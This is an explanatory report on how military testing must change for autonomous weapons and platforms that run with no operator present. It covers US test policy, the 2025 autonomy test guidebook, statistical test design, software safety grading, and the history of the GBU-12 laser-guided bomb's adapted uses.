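# Testing autonomous military systems when no operator can be assumed present

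## What military testing is and what it assumed about the operator

In military test and evaluation, testing means finding out what a weapon, vehicle or other piece of equipment does. People fire the gun, sail the ship or jam the radio, and record what happens. Evaluation means judging what the results mean for the equipment's use. In the United States, Congress and the Department of Defense (which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) set the rules for both.

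For most of its history, military testing has taken for granted that a trained person would be at the controls. That person would notice when something went wrong, often fix it, and eventually find uses for the equipment that its designers had not considered. Autonomous aircraft, ships and munitions run for long stretches without such a person, so the assumption no longer holds for them.

### Developmental and operational testing

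Developmental testing takes place while engineers design and build a system. Its purpose is to find faults while they are still cheap to fix and to check the system against its specification. If the specification calls for a radio with a range of ten kilometres, testers set two radios ten kilometres apart and measure the signal. The manufacturer and government test teams share this work. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.89* (2020) sets out the general rules, and the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees the larger programmes. The results inform decisions about what to redesign, whether the programme may move to its next phase, and whether the system is ready for operational testing.

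Operational testing comes later and checks whether the forces that will use a system can do their job with it in realistic combat conditions. The same radio may reach its ten kilometres and still be useless to a soldier who cannot turn the dial in winter gloves. Under the Department of Defense instruction *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), each military department has its own independent test agency, which plans and runs the tests and reports directly to the chief of the service. The initial operational test informs the decision to start full-rate production of a major weapon or to field a software product.

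The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent, sits above the service agencies. In section 139 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, Congress made the Director independent of the officials who buy weapons and barred the Director from any responsibility for developmental testing beyond giving advice. Congress probably added this restriction so that the office would not later evaluate a design it had helped to shape. The Director and the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering publish a joint list of the programmes they watch.

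The Director's office has shrunk a good deal. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30; by that September it had 45. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled. The auditors reported a higher risk of undetected faults but no confirmed case of one. Hegseth argued that the cuts would save $300 million a year and make the force more efficient. The Pentagon has also stopped publishing its weapons testing reports, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), so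 outsiders will find it harder to check the results.

### The user in the legal definition

Congress defined operational testing as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, that determines whether equipment is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users". Congress assumed that the equipment would have a user, and that the user would have ordinary skill. A manufacturer's test pilot can be skilled enough to get a bad aircraft through a demonstration, but a commander would learn little from that result about what an ordinary squadron could do.

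The Department of Defense applied the same idea in its detailed rules. Initial operational tests must use trained operators, and the contractor's employees may take part only in the roles they would have in real operations. Effectiveness is the degree to which "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions, so the tests evaluate people and machine together. Suitability, which is roughly whether the system is practical for a force to use in the field, includes staffing, training and the interface between human and machine.

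A result for people and machine together can hide a great deal about the machine. Suppose that the machine goes wrong in a fraction *f* of missions, that the operator catches and corrects a fraction *c* of those faults, and that the operator's own mistakes spoil a further fraction *h* of missions. Treating the two kinds of failure as separate, the failure rate in the test is

*f*(1 − *c*) + *h*.

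In an invented example, the machine errs in 10 missions out of 100, the operator rescues 9 of those 10, and operator error ruins 2 others. The test then shows 3 failures in 100. If the operator is removed and not replaced, the same machine fails 10 times in 100. Removing the operator also removes *h*, so it improves the result whenever *h* is larger than *fc*. An ordinary operational test yields only the total, so unless the testers logged every time the operator stepped in, nobody can work out afterwards how much of a good score was due to the machine.

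The statutory phrase still applies to autonomous systems, because the crew that launches an autonomous drone and the commander who sends it are both using it. Testers can study how well those people plan a mission, understand the machine's limits and decide when not to launch it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of autonomous systems and systems that incorporate artificial intelligence (AI), still requires evaluation of the human-machine team, including usability. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples. It leaves out reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, which is a large gap given how much current AI relies on both.

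Proposed reforms also rely heavily on users. GAO has asked the Department to involve testers earlier, test in repeated rounds and keep taking input from end users while a system is being developed. According to GAO, the Department was still planning its policy revisions in March 2026. More contact with users would also help with autonomous systems, but it cannot provide evidence of how those systems behave during the hours when no user is involved.

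### Planned uses and adapted ones

Suppose an army buys a truck to carry food and ammunition by road from depots to units some way behind the front, with drivers from its transport companies. That description of who will use the truck, where and for what mission is its *concept of operations* (CONOPS). *Tactics* are the specific ways the drivers carry out that mission, such as keeping fifty metres between vehicles, taking a different route each day and driving without headlights after dark. Tactics can change overnight, for example after an ambush, while a concept of operations may last for years.

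Before the purchase, testers drove the truck with loads of up to five tonnes, on roads and firm tracks, and through water up to the axles. The truck's *operating envelope* is the range of conditions in which such tests have shown that it performs acceptably. It may also perform well outside the envelope, but nobody has shown that it does. The Department requires test scenarios to derive partly from the concept of operations, so the envelope tends to match the use that planners expected.

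A unit short of ambulances might bolt stretchers into the back of a truck that was tested for other work and send it across ploughed fields to collect the wounded. This is called *adapted use*, which means using a fielded system for a mission, place, target or tactic other than those for which it was tested. Armies do this routinely and often benefit from it. It is tolerable with an ordinary truck because the driver feels the vehicle lean on the first slope, slows down, and tells the next driver to go round by the hedge. The driver has in effect run a small test and acted on the result, without writing a test report.

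A driverless truck on the same errand has only the responses its designers gave it. If they never considered a high load on a soft slope, the truck may take the slope at road speed. Even a seemingly trivial change of tactics can take it outside its envelope. A driver with night-vision goggles can manage without headlights, with some difficulty, but a truck that steers by ordinary cameras may lose the road. Because nobody has declared a new mission, people may not realize that the old evidence no longer applies.

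### Degrees of absence

In this report, an operator is absent when no person is in continuous control of the system, although someone may still launch it, check on it at intervals or recall it. How much that person can do depends on the communications link. A pilot who continuously controls a drone from a ground station is not absent. The Department calls such a drone a remotely operated platform.

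With a steady link, a supervisor ashore might watch several crewless boats on a screen while each steers itself, and can order any of them to stop. But the supervisor learns only what the sensors pick up and the screen displays, while a sailor on board would feel an odd vibration or smell hot oil. The supervisor also has to divide attention among the boats. A test of this arrangement has to cover the boat, the link, the display and the supervisor, and measure the time from the first sign of trouble to an effective command.

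With a *broken or jammed link*, the supervisor is still on duty but can do nothing. The boat must carry on, wait, go home or shut down, and any of these can be the wrong choice. A boat that stops may drift into a shipping lane, and one that carries on may continue an attack that its commander has just called off. In war, the enemy may choose when the link fails. Testers therefore need to cut the link at awkward moments. They should also restore it, because a supervisor who regains contact after twenty minutes must first work out what the boat has been doing.

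With *no supervisor after launch*, as with a missile that carries no data link, people must choose the target or area, set the timing and judge whether conditions are right before launch. Nobody can cancel the mission once it has begun. The evidence has to cover everything that may happen from launch to impact or return, as well as the planning tools and training that the launch crew uses to make the launch decision.

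A single machine can pass through all these conditions in an afternoon. Good test results with a steady link are weak evidence that the machine can be trusted under jamming, and a claim that a system has "human supervision" means little unless we know how often the supervisor can reach it.

### Autonomous weapons and unarmed platforms

US policy on autonomous weapons draws a different line, based on who selects the target. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (2023) defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A system is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not every tank of a given model, so a weapon sent to hunt for any tank of that model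 counts as autonomous.

This distinction is separate from how absent the operator is. A "fire and forget" homing missile may have no supervisor after launch, yet it is semi-autonomous if its crew chose the target and used the missile in a way that makes hitting a wrong target unlikely. An air-defence gun that can choose and shoot at incoming missiles by itself is autonomous, even if its crew is standing beside it and can override it. The Department calls such a gun an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. The semi-autonomous missile may still be the harder of the two to test, because no one can correct it in flight.

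Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, found that people routinely conflate the terms for different degrees of autonomy, and noted that an update of the directive was pending. Contrary to a common belief, US policy does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each use of force (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The directive calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that a commander might meet well before launch.

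Official statements have added to the confusion. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reported that US targeting doctrine, as revised in April 2026, describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The two statements can both be true if the official was describing only present systems, but then the assurance does not cover the systems testers will have to examine next.

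Many autonomous platforms, such as survey boats, supply aircraft and reconnaissance drones, carry no weapons. The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) expressly excludes unarmed platforms, so the special safeguards for autonomous weapons do not apply to them, though the general instructions on testing do. A crewless cargo ship can still run down a fishing boat, and the absence of an operator raises much the same problems of evidence as it does on an armed vessel.

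### Three duties in the burden of proof

When a system's use changes, someone ought to show that the new use is still acceptably safe. This involves three separate duties: noticing the change, producing evidence about the new use, and accepting the remaining risk.

The truck driver on the ploughed field could do all of this in a few seconds, by feeling the lean, trying a lower speed and deciding to go on. With no driver, the duties tend to fall to different people. Noticing may depend on an analyst who reads the vehicle's logs, or on a unit that reports its new tactic. Evidence may have to come from engineers and a test range in another country. A commander or official with the right authority must accept the risk, and may never have seen the vehicle move. Each of them can reasonably assume that one of the others is handling the problem. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and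 Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes safety responsibility as shifting from the user to the designer, developer and tester, but those people are rarely present when a unit tries something new. Directive 3000.09 provides for monitoring changes and retesting, but only for weapons.

Three questions therefore recur in the cases that follow. What must testing now demonstrate if no operator will be there to notice and correct the machine's faults? How do concepts of operations and tactics change for such platforms? And who must prove that a platform is still safe when its use changes?

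## The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook: what a test must show once the machine does the operator's work

In September 2025 the Pentagon's developmental testing office published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, which addresses the first of these questions in about 200 pages. It is mainly for independent government test teams. A key challenge it describes is that no human operator is in continuous control, so the machine has to perceive its surroundings, interpret them, choose and act by itself. The guidebook covers 15 challenges and 29 methods, but the Department of Defense does not claim that the methods are sufficient.

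Participants in a 2022 workshop on testing autonomous systems ranked safety as the most critical challenge. Safety is harder to demonstrate than an ability such as finding mines, which a tester can simply watch, because the tester has to show that hazards are absent, and no number of successful runs quite does that. On an ordinary ship, the crew provides independent protection against hazards the testers missed. Sailors spend years learning to avoid danger, and the Department of Defense calls transferring that knowledge into a design "a massive, complicated endeavor". Its guidebook leaves organisational roles out of scope, so it does not settle how the designer, developer and tester should divide the responsibility they take over from the user, or whether testers may hold up a programme.

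The things examiners leave out when they certify people show how much an operator contributes. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), written at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, discusses the ordinary driving test. The examiner of a sixteen-year-old checks little more than whether the candidate can apply existing skills to a car. Evolution, school and sixteen years of life have already tested the candidate's eyesight, coordination and wish to stay alive. Testers can't assume any of this about a self-driving car. Porter and colleagues suggest starting from the human examination, listing everything examiners take for granted, and testing the machine on each item.

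### The loop on an undersea vehicle

The Department of Defense divides the operator's work into parts using the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, a model of how an agent makes decisions, and applies it to a sample autonomous undersea vehicle. The example that follows adds a mission in which the vehicle must search the approach to a harbour for mines and reach a pick-up point by dawn.

On a crewed minehunter, a sonar operator does much of the *observing*. If the picture turns grainy, the operator tries another setting, asks whether a ship is passing, and begins to suspect an equipment fault. An autonomous vehicle has to convert echoes into digital data, filter out background noise and detect faulty sensors by itself. Testers can lay dummy mines at known positions and count detections and false alarms in quiet water, in noisy water and over mud. They should also miscalibrate one sensor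 before a run, disconnect another halfway through, and record what the vehicle does next. An acoustic modem can interfere with sonar, so the modem should be transmitting during some runs.

To *orient* is to work out what the observations mean. A crew that hears an echo looks at the chart and remembers from the briefing that a wreck lies there. The vehicle compares the echo with its *world model*, the information available to its software about its surroundings, its own condition and its mission. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), another study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, distinguishes an incorrect world model from an incomplete one. A better chart will fix a model that is incorrect because it puts the wreck 200 metres too far east, but not one that is incomplete because it cannot represent a drifting fishing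 net. Testers can look for both faults by starting many runs with different settings, some deliberately false, and comparing the vehicle's internal map with the true one.

If the battery can't cover both a closer look at a doubtful contact and a punctual return, the captain *decides* between them and may depart slightly from orders. In the vehicle, planning software generates possible sequences of movements, and another component ranks the goals and selects one sequence. Testers should create conflicts between goals, for example by keeping a fishing boat overhead when the vehicle is due to surface. They should repeat these tests after each software update, because a change to one behaviour can disrupt another.

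It is harder to define what counts as a pass for an autonomous system than for a human crew. A concept of operations for a crew leaves much unsaid because its writers can rely on sailors to fill in the rest. The Department of Defense warns that for an autonomous system, somebody must make those assumptions explicit for both the designer and the tester. Even simple tasks can be specified badly. In the Department's example, systems engineers who know little about autonomy require a robot arm to touch no objects and also to grasp a tool.

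*Acting* seems closest to what ordinary testing covers. A helmsman who finds the boat sluggish automatically gives it more rudder. The vehicle's control software has only built-in assumptions about how the hull turns, which its developers may have got wrong. Sea trials in strong currents, with a full payload and with one thruster disabled, would show whether the vehicle still goes where the software steers it.

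A vehicle can pass separate tests of all four steps and still fail as a whole. For example, a vehicle travelling at 2 metres a second might detect a rock by sonar 30 metres ahead. Processing the echo takes 1 second, classifying it 2, planning a turn 2 and moving the rudder 1. Each delay may be within its specification, but the vehicle covers 12 metres in those 6 seconds. If it needs 20 metres to turn away, it hits the rock, because only 18 remain. A test of the planner alone, with instant and perfect inputs, would have shown the vehicle turning with 6 metres to spare. The Department warns that testing with ideal inputs leads to this kind of overestimate.

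### Billions of combinations

Each of these tests is run under one set of conditions, and testers can try only a few of the sets the vehicle might meet. *Coverage* is the range of input conditions under which testers understand the system. The Department of Defense lists ten factors for weather alone. Terrain, clutter, threats and friendly forces add more, and the department estimates that there could easily be billions or trillions of combinations of conditions and scenarios.

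It doesn't take many factors to get there. With 15 factors at 4 levels each (say, no current, weak, moderate and strong), the number of combinations is

4¹⁵ = 1,073,741,824.

At one test a minute, a test team would need about 2,040 years. Five more factors bring the total to 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that simulated 1,000 runs a second would finish the first set in 12 days and the second in 35 years. Ships with crews faced conditions just as varied, but a crew adjusts to most of them as they come up, so testers had less need to try each one.

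*Design of experiments* is the usual statistical remedy, and the Department's regulations require testers to use methods of this kind. The tester chooses a limited set of runs from which a statistician can estimate how each factor affects performance. A common model treats performance as a baseline, plus an effect for each factor, plus an effect for each pair of factors:

*y* = *μ* + Σ*αᵢ* + Σ*βᵢⱼ* + error.

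With 4 levels, each of the 15 factors adds 3 unknowns, for a total of 45. Each of the 105 pairs of factors adds 3 × 3 = 9, for another 945. Including the baseline, there are 991 unknowns, so about a thousand well-chosen runs, plus repeats to measure random variation, can in principle replace the roughly one billion needed to test every combination. This assumes that three or more factors together have no effect beyond what the single factors and pairs predict.

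*Pairwise testing*, which comes from software engineering, needs even fewer runs because it only looks for failures and doesn't estimate effects. The tester arranges the runs so that every level of each factor occurs at least once with every level of every other factor. For 15 factors at 4 levels, 32 runs are enough. If the vehicle gets lost whenever a strong current coincides with a muddy bottom, at least one run will include that combination. If it gets lost only when the battery is also low, the runs may miss the failure, because any three factors have 64 combinations and 32 runs can include at most half of them. A run may also go well by luck despite a bad combination. Neither method can find the effect of a factor that nobody put on the list.

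### Why a good design may still miss the failure

Sparrow and colleagues argue that standard designs cannot guarantee adequate coverage of an autonomous system, partly because it has so many possible states and partly because its responses are too complex and nonlinear. A slight change in the water might lead the vehicle to classify an object as a mine instead of a rock, which would change everything it does afterwards. A model that includes only single effects and pairwise interactions tends to smooth over such jumps. The vehicle's behavior also depends on what is in its memory, so two runs in identical water can turn out differently because of something that happened an hour earlier.

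Instead of mapping the conditions, testers might estimate a failure rate from random runs. For that they need the *operational profile*, which is how often each kind of condition occurs in use. Sparrow and colleagues expect it to be unknown even when there is no enemy. Suppose the vehicle fails in 10% of runs in murky water and never fails elsewhere. If 1% of the test runs take place in murky water, the expected failure rate is 0.1%. If an enemy then lays its mines so that half of all searches take place in murky water, the rate rises to 5%, even though the vehicle hasn't changed.

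Porter and colleagues accept much of this and would still keep design of experiments. They think the main problem is that testers do not know what drives the machine's decisions. Engineers can test an aircraft at a few points near the edge of its flight envelope and trust the region in between, because they know from aerodynamics which factors matter. No such theory covers the decisions of autonomous machines in general. Their example is a car trained and tested on roads where the edge usually rises, at a kerb or a bank. The car may learn to detect the rise, do well in every test of edge detection, and then drive off a cliff. More tests on similar roads would make people more confident in the car without revealing the flaw.

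Porter and colleagues therefore want testers to obtain a model of how the machine makes decisions, use it to predict behaviour, and try to prove the predictions wrong, first in simulation and then live. Once those attempts have failed, testers can test a sparse sample of conditions and use the model to infer behaviour in the rest. An unexpectedly good result counts against the model just as an unexpectedly bad one does, because testers failed to predict it. Commanders can at least plan around behaviour that is bad but predictable. They also favour sequential designs, in which testers use the results of each batch of runs to choose the next, though they acknowledge unsolved problems in adapting these designs to autonomous military systems.

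### Simulation and mixed tests

The Department of Defense recommends a more practical approach, which is to start small. A test team first runs many cheap simulations of one component, such as the mine classifier and the sonar that feeds it, to find roughly where it works and where it fails. The team then reserves its expensive sea trials for the most informative conditions and skips those where success or failure is already clear. If the sea trial results differ from the simulation, engineers correct the simulation and run it again. They then add components one at a time until they are testing the whole vehicle. Search software can help by steering the simulations towards conditions where a small change makes a large difference to the outcome.

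This saves live runs, but if the simulation wrongly rates a condition as easy, the team will skip it at sea and may never discover the mistake. It seems prudent to reserve a few live runs for conditions the simulation rates as easy.

Simulation suits the orienting and deciding steps best, because they take place entirely inside the computer. Testers can run the vehicle's actual software on artificial sonar data and see what it does. The sea is harder to simulate, and an enemy who conceals its tactics is harder still. Some autonomy software also runs properly only in real time. At that speed, 1,000 computers running six-hour missions all year would complete about 1.46 million, or 0.14% of the 1.07 billion combinations.

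*Live, virtual and constructive testing* combines simulation with real equipment. The live part might be the actual vehicle in the water at a test range. In the virtual part, a real person operates a simulated system, perhaps as a supervisor at the console of a simulated mother ship. In the constructive part, simulated crews operate simulated warships, and the test team feeds the noise of those ships into the vehicle's sonar processing. The team can then test the vehicle against a hostile fleet without assembling one or risking a collision. The Department suggests beginning with mostly constructive elements and adding virtual and live ones as the design matures. Because the artificial noise bypasses the sonar's hardware, the team must still test that hardware with real sound in the water.

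These replies are sensible, but they do not supply the guarantee that Sparrow and colleagues found missing. They make the case for the vehicle depend less on the number of runs and more on the accuracy of two models, one of how the machine decides and one of the world around it. Sparrow and colleagues themselves recommend something similar, with testers searching efficiently for trouble spots and building an argument from all the available evidence (an assurance case). Engineers already build such cases for explosives, where the permitted chance of a catastrophic failure is typically below one in a million, too low to confirm by testing alone.

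### How the safety standard grades software

The operator's absence also affects how closely engineers must examine the software. Under the Department's 2012 standard for system safety, *MIL-STD-882E*, engineers start from a hazard, such as the undersea vehicle surfacing beneath a ferry, and rate the severity of the accident that could result. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost $10 million or more, and critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability.

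For most hazards, the engineers then estimate how likely the accident is. The probability that software contains a particular mistake is hard to estimate meaningfully, so for software they first assess how much control it has over the hazard. They assign the software a *software control category* based on its autonomy, its authority and whether there are independent backups. The category and the severity together determine a criticality index, where 1 requires the most work.

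| Software control category | Chance to prevent the accident | Index if catastrophic | Index if critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | No assured way to detect the fault and intervene | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Time for an independent safeguard to intervene, or an operator must act at once on what the software displays | 1 | 2 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Someone or something else must complete the software's command, and independent backups exist | 2 | 3 |
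| 4. Influential | Software informs the operator, who need not act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Software has no control over the hazard | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they may skip analysing the code, and at index 3 they may also skip analysing the design. At index 4 they only have to carry out safety-specific testing.

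In an early version of the undersea vehicle, the software might only request permission to surface. A supervisor checks the water and confirms, and a separate collision sensor can block the ascent. This puts the software in category 3, and because the accident could kill people, the index is 2. If the designers remove both the supervisor and the sensor, the software moves to category 1 and the index to 1. Engineers must then analyse the code too, because a coding error that used to produce a bad request, which a person could refuse, now empties the ballast tanks. If they don't do the required work, they must record the software's contribution to risk as high instead of serious, as it would have been before.

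For a catastrophic hazard, however, category 2 software already has an index of 1, the most demanding level, so removing the last chance to intervene does not increase the required analysis. A nominal supervisor does not justify a less autonomous category if an enemy can jam the link. Engineers could instead fit an independent monitor that takes over near a safety limit (runtime assurance). This might move the main software from category 1 to category 2, but they would have to show that the monitor works.

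The standard is still in revision E. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists an amendment of 27 September 2023 as the latest version. The Pentagon briefing *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) linked that amendment to the Department's plan for reducing civilian harm and reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. Revision F was then only a possibility.

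### Recording what a crew could have explained

After a bad run with a crewed minehunter, the test team can ask the crew what happened. The sonar operator may say that the echo looked like a rock, or the captain that the battery was low. People misremember and make excuses, but their answers usually help the testers work out where to look. The testers can't question the undersea vehicle this way. If it returns without reporting a mine, the sonar may have missed the echo, or the software may have classified the mine as a rock, placed it outside the search area, or given priority to returning on time. Each fault needs a different repair, but the testers can't tell them apart by watching from the surface.

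Sparrow and colleagues illustrate the problem with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Writing before the investigation was finished, they suggested several possible explanations. The car might have misclassified the pedestrian as a harmless object such as a plastic bag, misjudged where the pedestrian was, or predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time. Or it might have recognised the danger and left the response to the safety driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the software had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but had never classified them correctly or predicted their path. Investigators could reconstruct this only because the car had recorded what its software was doing.

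The Department of Defense uses the term *cognitive instrumentation* for building tools into the machine that record its sensor readings, its internal picture of its surroundings and how it reached each decision. Testers can then trace a failure to a coding error, an inadequate algorithm, poor training data or a broken sensor. The recordings must also be in a form that people can compare with what actually happened. A file of several million numbers from inside a neural network can accurately record the machine's state without explaining anything. The Department concedes that testers may still need separate tools for explaining AI. It also concedes that resources for cognitive instrumentation are currently lacking, which is a serious gap because the method has to replace the operator's debriefing.

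Engineers have to plan for the recording early, because it takes up space, weight and power that the vehicle may not have to spare. The government also needs the legal right to see the results. Porter and colleagues report that contractors' proprietary claims have already kept testers from seeing inside several systems that would otherwise be transparent. They recommend building into each system a way to record data about itself and pass it on securely, so that testers can also learn from exercises and real operations. Such records might show that a unit has started using the vehicle for something nobody tested. The Department calls this problem mission evolution and treats it separately, using a laser-guided bomb as its example.

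## The GBU-12 bomb and new uses: what operators did and what evidence must replace them

The GBU-12 is an ordinary 500-pound bomb with a laser seeker on its nose and steering fins. Someone in the air or on the ground shines a laser at the target, and the bomb steers towards the reflected light. It entered service in about 1976. According to the Department of Defense, engineers built it to destroy static targets such as buildings, and aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. The Department expects that autonomous systems will also need to be put to new uses. It thinks testers will probably have to prove that those uses work, because no operator will be continuously present to do so.

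The bomb's origins may not have been so simple. Wikiwand's *GBU-12 Paveway II*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, traces it to the Air Force's wish during the Vietnam War for a lighter, more manoeuvrable weapon that could hit moving targets on the Ho Chi Minh trail. That is weak evidence, but the Department cites none for its own version. Whatever the designers intended, the bomb's guidance did not suit moving targets well, and pilots compensated for this for decades.

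### Aiming ahead of a truck

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Smart Weapons*, a laser-guided bomb in the last part of its fall keeps its direction of travel pointed at the laser spot. It therefore heads for where the spot is now rather than where a moving truck will be when the bomb lands. A truck at 80 kilometres an hour covers 22 metres every second. If the steering lags by half a second (an invented figure), the bomb lands 11 metres behind the truck.

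Operators already knew how to compensate for the bomb's other weaknesses. Air Power Australia describes its guidance as primitive, which means a bomb released at low level may fall short. In a level drop from high altitude, an operator could correct the path by placing the laser spot slightly behind the target. Operators could also toss the bomb upwards and switch on the laser only a few seconds before impact.

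StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2002), a short item on a military news site about laser-guided bombs in general, described how pilots in Afghanistan quickly learned to "lead" convoys travelling at 80 kilometres an hour or more by keeping the laser ahead of them. The Christian Science Monitor's *US Air Force uses new guided bomb in Iraq* (2008) reported that pilots in Iraq also adjusted their techniques to the weapons they had, because most bombs intended for moving targets were meant for tanks, which are slower than a civilian car and cannot follow it down a back road.

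A pilot who tried something new over Afghanistan was varying a technique that others had already tested and taught. The preface to Alaskan Air Command's *Laser Guided Bombs*, a military manual, explains that the services had refined their procedures for pointing lasers in a series of joint tests, and had concluded that the procedures worked only after extensive joint training.

The Air Force also developed a bomb better suited to hitting moving targets, the GBU-54, which combines GPS with laser guidance and keeps updating its destination as the pilot follows the target with the laser. In tests, it hit a vehicle moving at 24 kilometres an hour, then one at 40, then one at 64, according to StrategyPage (2006). Branum reports in *Balad warfighters unleash new weapon aginst mobile insurgent targets* that two F-16 pilots first used the bomb in combat against a moving vehicle in August 2008. If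 StrategyPage's figures are right, the fastest test target by 2006 was slower than the convoys that pilots had been bombing in Afghanistan several years earlier.

Pilots of the newest aircraft still had to compensate for the limits of its targeting system. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, describes 28 trials of the GBU-12 that operational testers ran in 2016 from F-35 fighters with early software. Of these, 22 were valid for scoring accuracy. The targeting system could not calculate how far ahead of a moving target to aim, and its tracker occasionally jumped from the target to another warm object. A cockpit switch moved the cursor at only one speed, so pilots could not mark moving targets by hand as Air Force procedures required. They instead used "simple rules of thumb", which the office warned might be ineffective or not permitted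 in combat, depending on the target's speed and the rules of engagement.

### The 1991 trial

The fullest account of crews trying out a new use of the GBU-12 comes from the Gulf War, although the targets there were tanks and other equipment that the Iraqis had dug into the sand. *Tank Plinking*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article by one airman who flew the missions and another who helped plan the air campaign, traces the idea to training flights in December 1990. The Air Force wanted to know whether aircraft with infrared targeting pods could attack supply lines at night and drop cluster bombs on armour, and its crews practised against the US Army's VII Corps. The cockpit videotapes also showed that armoured vehicles stood out clearly between sunset and midnight.

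Many people disliked the idea that followed, which was to circle over the Iraqi army at medium altitude and bomb its vehicles one by one. Crews had trained for years to fly in low against a single fixed target, and they considered the new tactic unnatural or even suicidal. Weapons experts had said 500-pound guided bombs would not be accurate enough to kill tanks. Colonel Tom Lennon, who commanded the F-111F wing, reacted badly when Brigadier General Buster Glosson explained the plan, but then put himself in the lead aircraft.

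Two F-111Fs, each carrying four GBU-12s, flew to a 60-by-30-mile area and attacked what they could find. Both returned undamaged, and their videotapes showed much better results than anyone had thought possible. Planners scheduled 44 more sorties for the next night. Over 23 days the F-111Fs flew 664 successful sorties of this kind.

This was an adapted use that began with a small, unrigorous test. Two sorties cannot establish a failure rate, and the figure of 664 successes is hard to interpret without the number of failures. The result also depended on other aircraft first suppressing the Iraqi air defences, a condition the generals had set in advance. Against intact defences, the crews' fears might have proved correct. But the people who approved the trial understood that condition, and they could see the results before committing more than two aircraft.

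### What the crews supplied

Crews and the officers close to them thought of the new uses. In Afghanistan the idea came from pilots who were missing fast convoys, and in 1991 it came from people who noticed warm tanks in videotapes made for another purpose. An uncrewed aircraft can carry the same camera, but somebody still has to look at the pictures without being told what to look for. An automatic report on whether the aircraft completed its assigned task would probably have left out the tanks.

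They also judged each shot. The F-111F's targeting pod worked best on large targets at short range, so the weapons officers had to learn to tell tanks from trucks and artillery while still miles away. A pilot aiming a laser ahead of a moving convoy has to guess its speed and watch for bends in the road. A specification written for attacks on buildings would have included very little of this.

A crew could *abort* an attack. If a bus pulls up beside the target, a pilot can keep the bomb on the aircraft, and after release there may still be time to move the laser to empty ground. An autonomous aircraft needs a rule for when to do this, and a new use can create reasons to stop that the designers never considered. For example, rules written for attacks on buildings would not cover a target vehicle that drives into a market.

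Finally, crews provided *feedback*, though others did not always accept it. US Central Command's system for assessing bomb damage could not take in videotape from the F-111Fs, and its staff had to be convinced that the crews' reports were accurate. When they accepted the reports, their estimate of Iraqi losses rose dramatically. Better recording on an autonomous aircraft would not be enough, because the people who receive the recording also have to believe it.

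Engineers can move some of this work into software one piece at a time. *F-35C targeting system guides weapon to moving target* (Ball, 2017) describes a March 2017 test in which an F-35C dropped an inert GBU-12 on a small pickup truck. New software compared the truck's speed and direction with the aircraft's height and speed, and delayed the release until the bomb could reach where the truck would be. An engineer on the test said the pilot no longer had to think about the target's speed. For safety, a driverless vehicle towed the truck on a trailer, repeating a route that someone had driven and recorded earlier.

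The bomb hit the truck, and the test team planned to use the results to certify the capability. A recorded route is repeatable, but it leaves out what a frightened driver might do on hearing an aircraft. The pilot could still choose the target and hold fire, so evidence from the test had to replace only one of the judgements that crews used to make. For a fully autonomous aircraft, testers would need evidence about all of them.

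### Whether the proof falls to testers

The Department of Defense argues that autonomous systems will need new uses as enemies change their equipment and tactics, and sometimes no other system will be able to do the job. Human operators have traditionally found new uses and refined them from one mission to the next. Because autonomous systems will not always have operators, testers will likely have to prove that a new use is promising, and then that it succeeds.

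Without a crew to correct a poor technique during the mission, someone has to find out beforehand whether the technique works, and testers have the ranges, instruments and statistical training to do it. But there will still be planners, launch crews and analysts who read the recordings, and the Department expects people who work with the first autonomous systems to build expertise. These people are much more likely than a test team to notice that a unit needs something new.

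Past proposals came from several sources. In February 1991, after some frustrating F-16 raids, officers of the 388th Fighter Wing suggested stationing an aircraft over the battlefield. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Day of the Killer Scouts* reports that General Glosson had just asked officers from Nellis Air Force Base to develop a similar tactical concept. More recently, the Air Force wanted the F-35A to have a better weapon against moving ground targets, so it requested and paid for the addition of the GBU-49, and the F-35 programme office agreed. Testing began after others had decided that the new use was worth having. DOT&E reported that the test centre flew the bomb once without releasing it, to check that the aircraft could carry it safely, and that the operational testers planned six drops.

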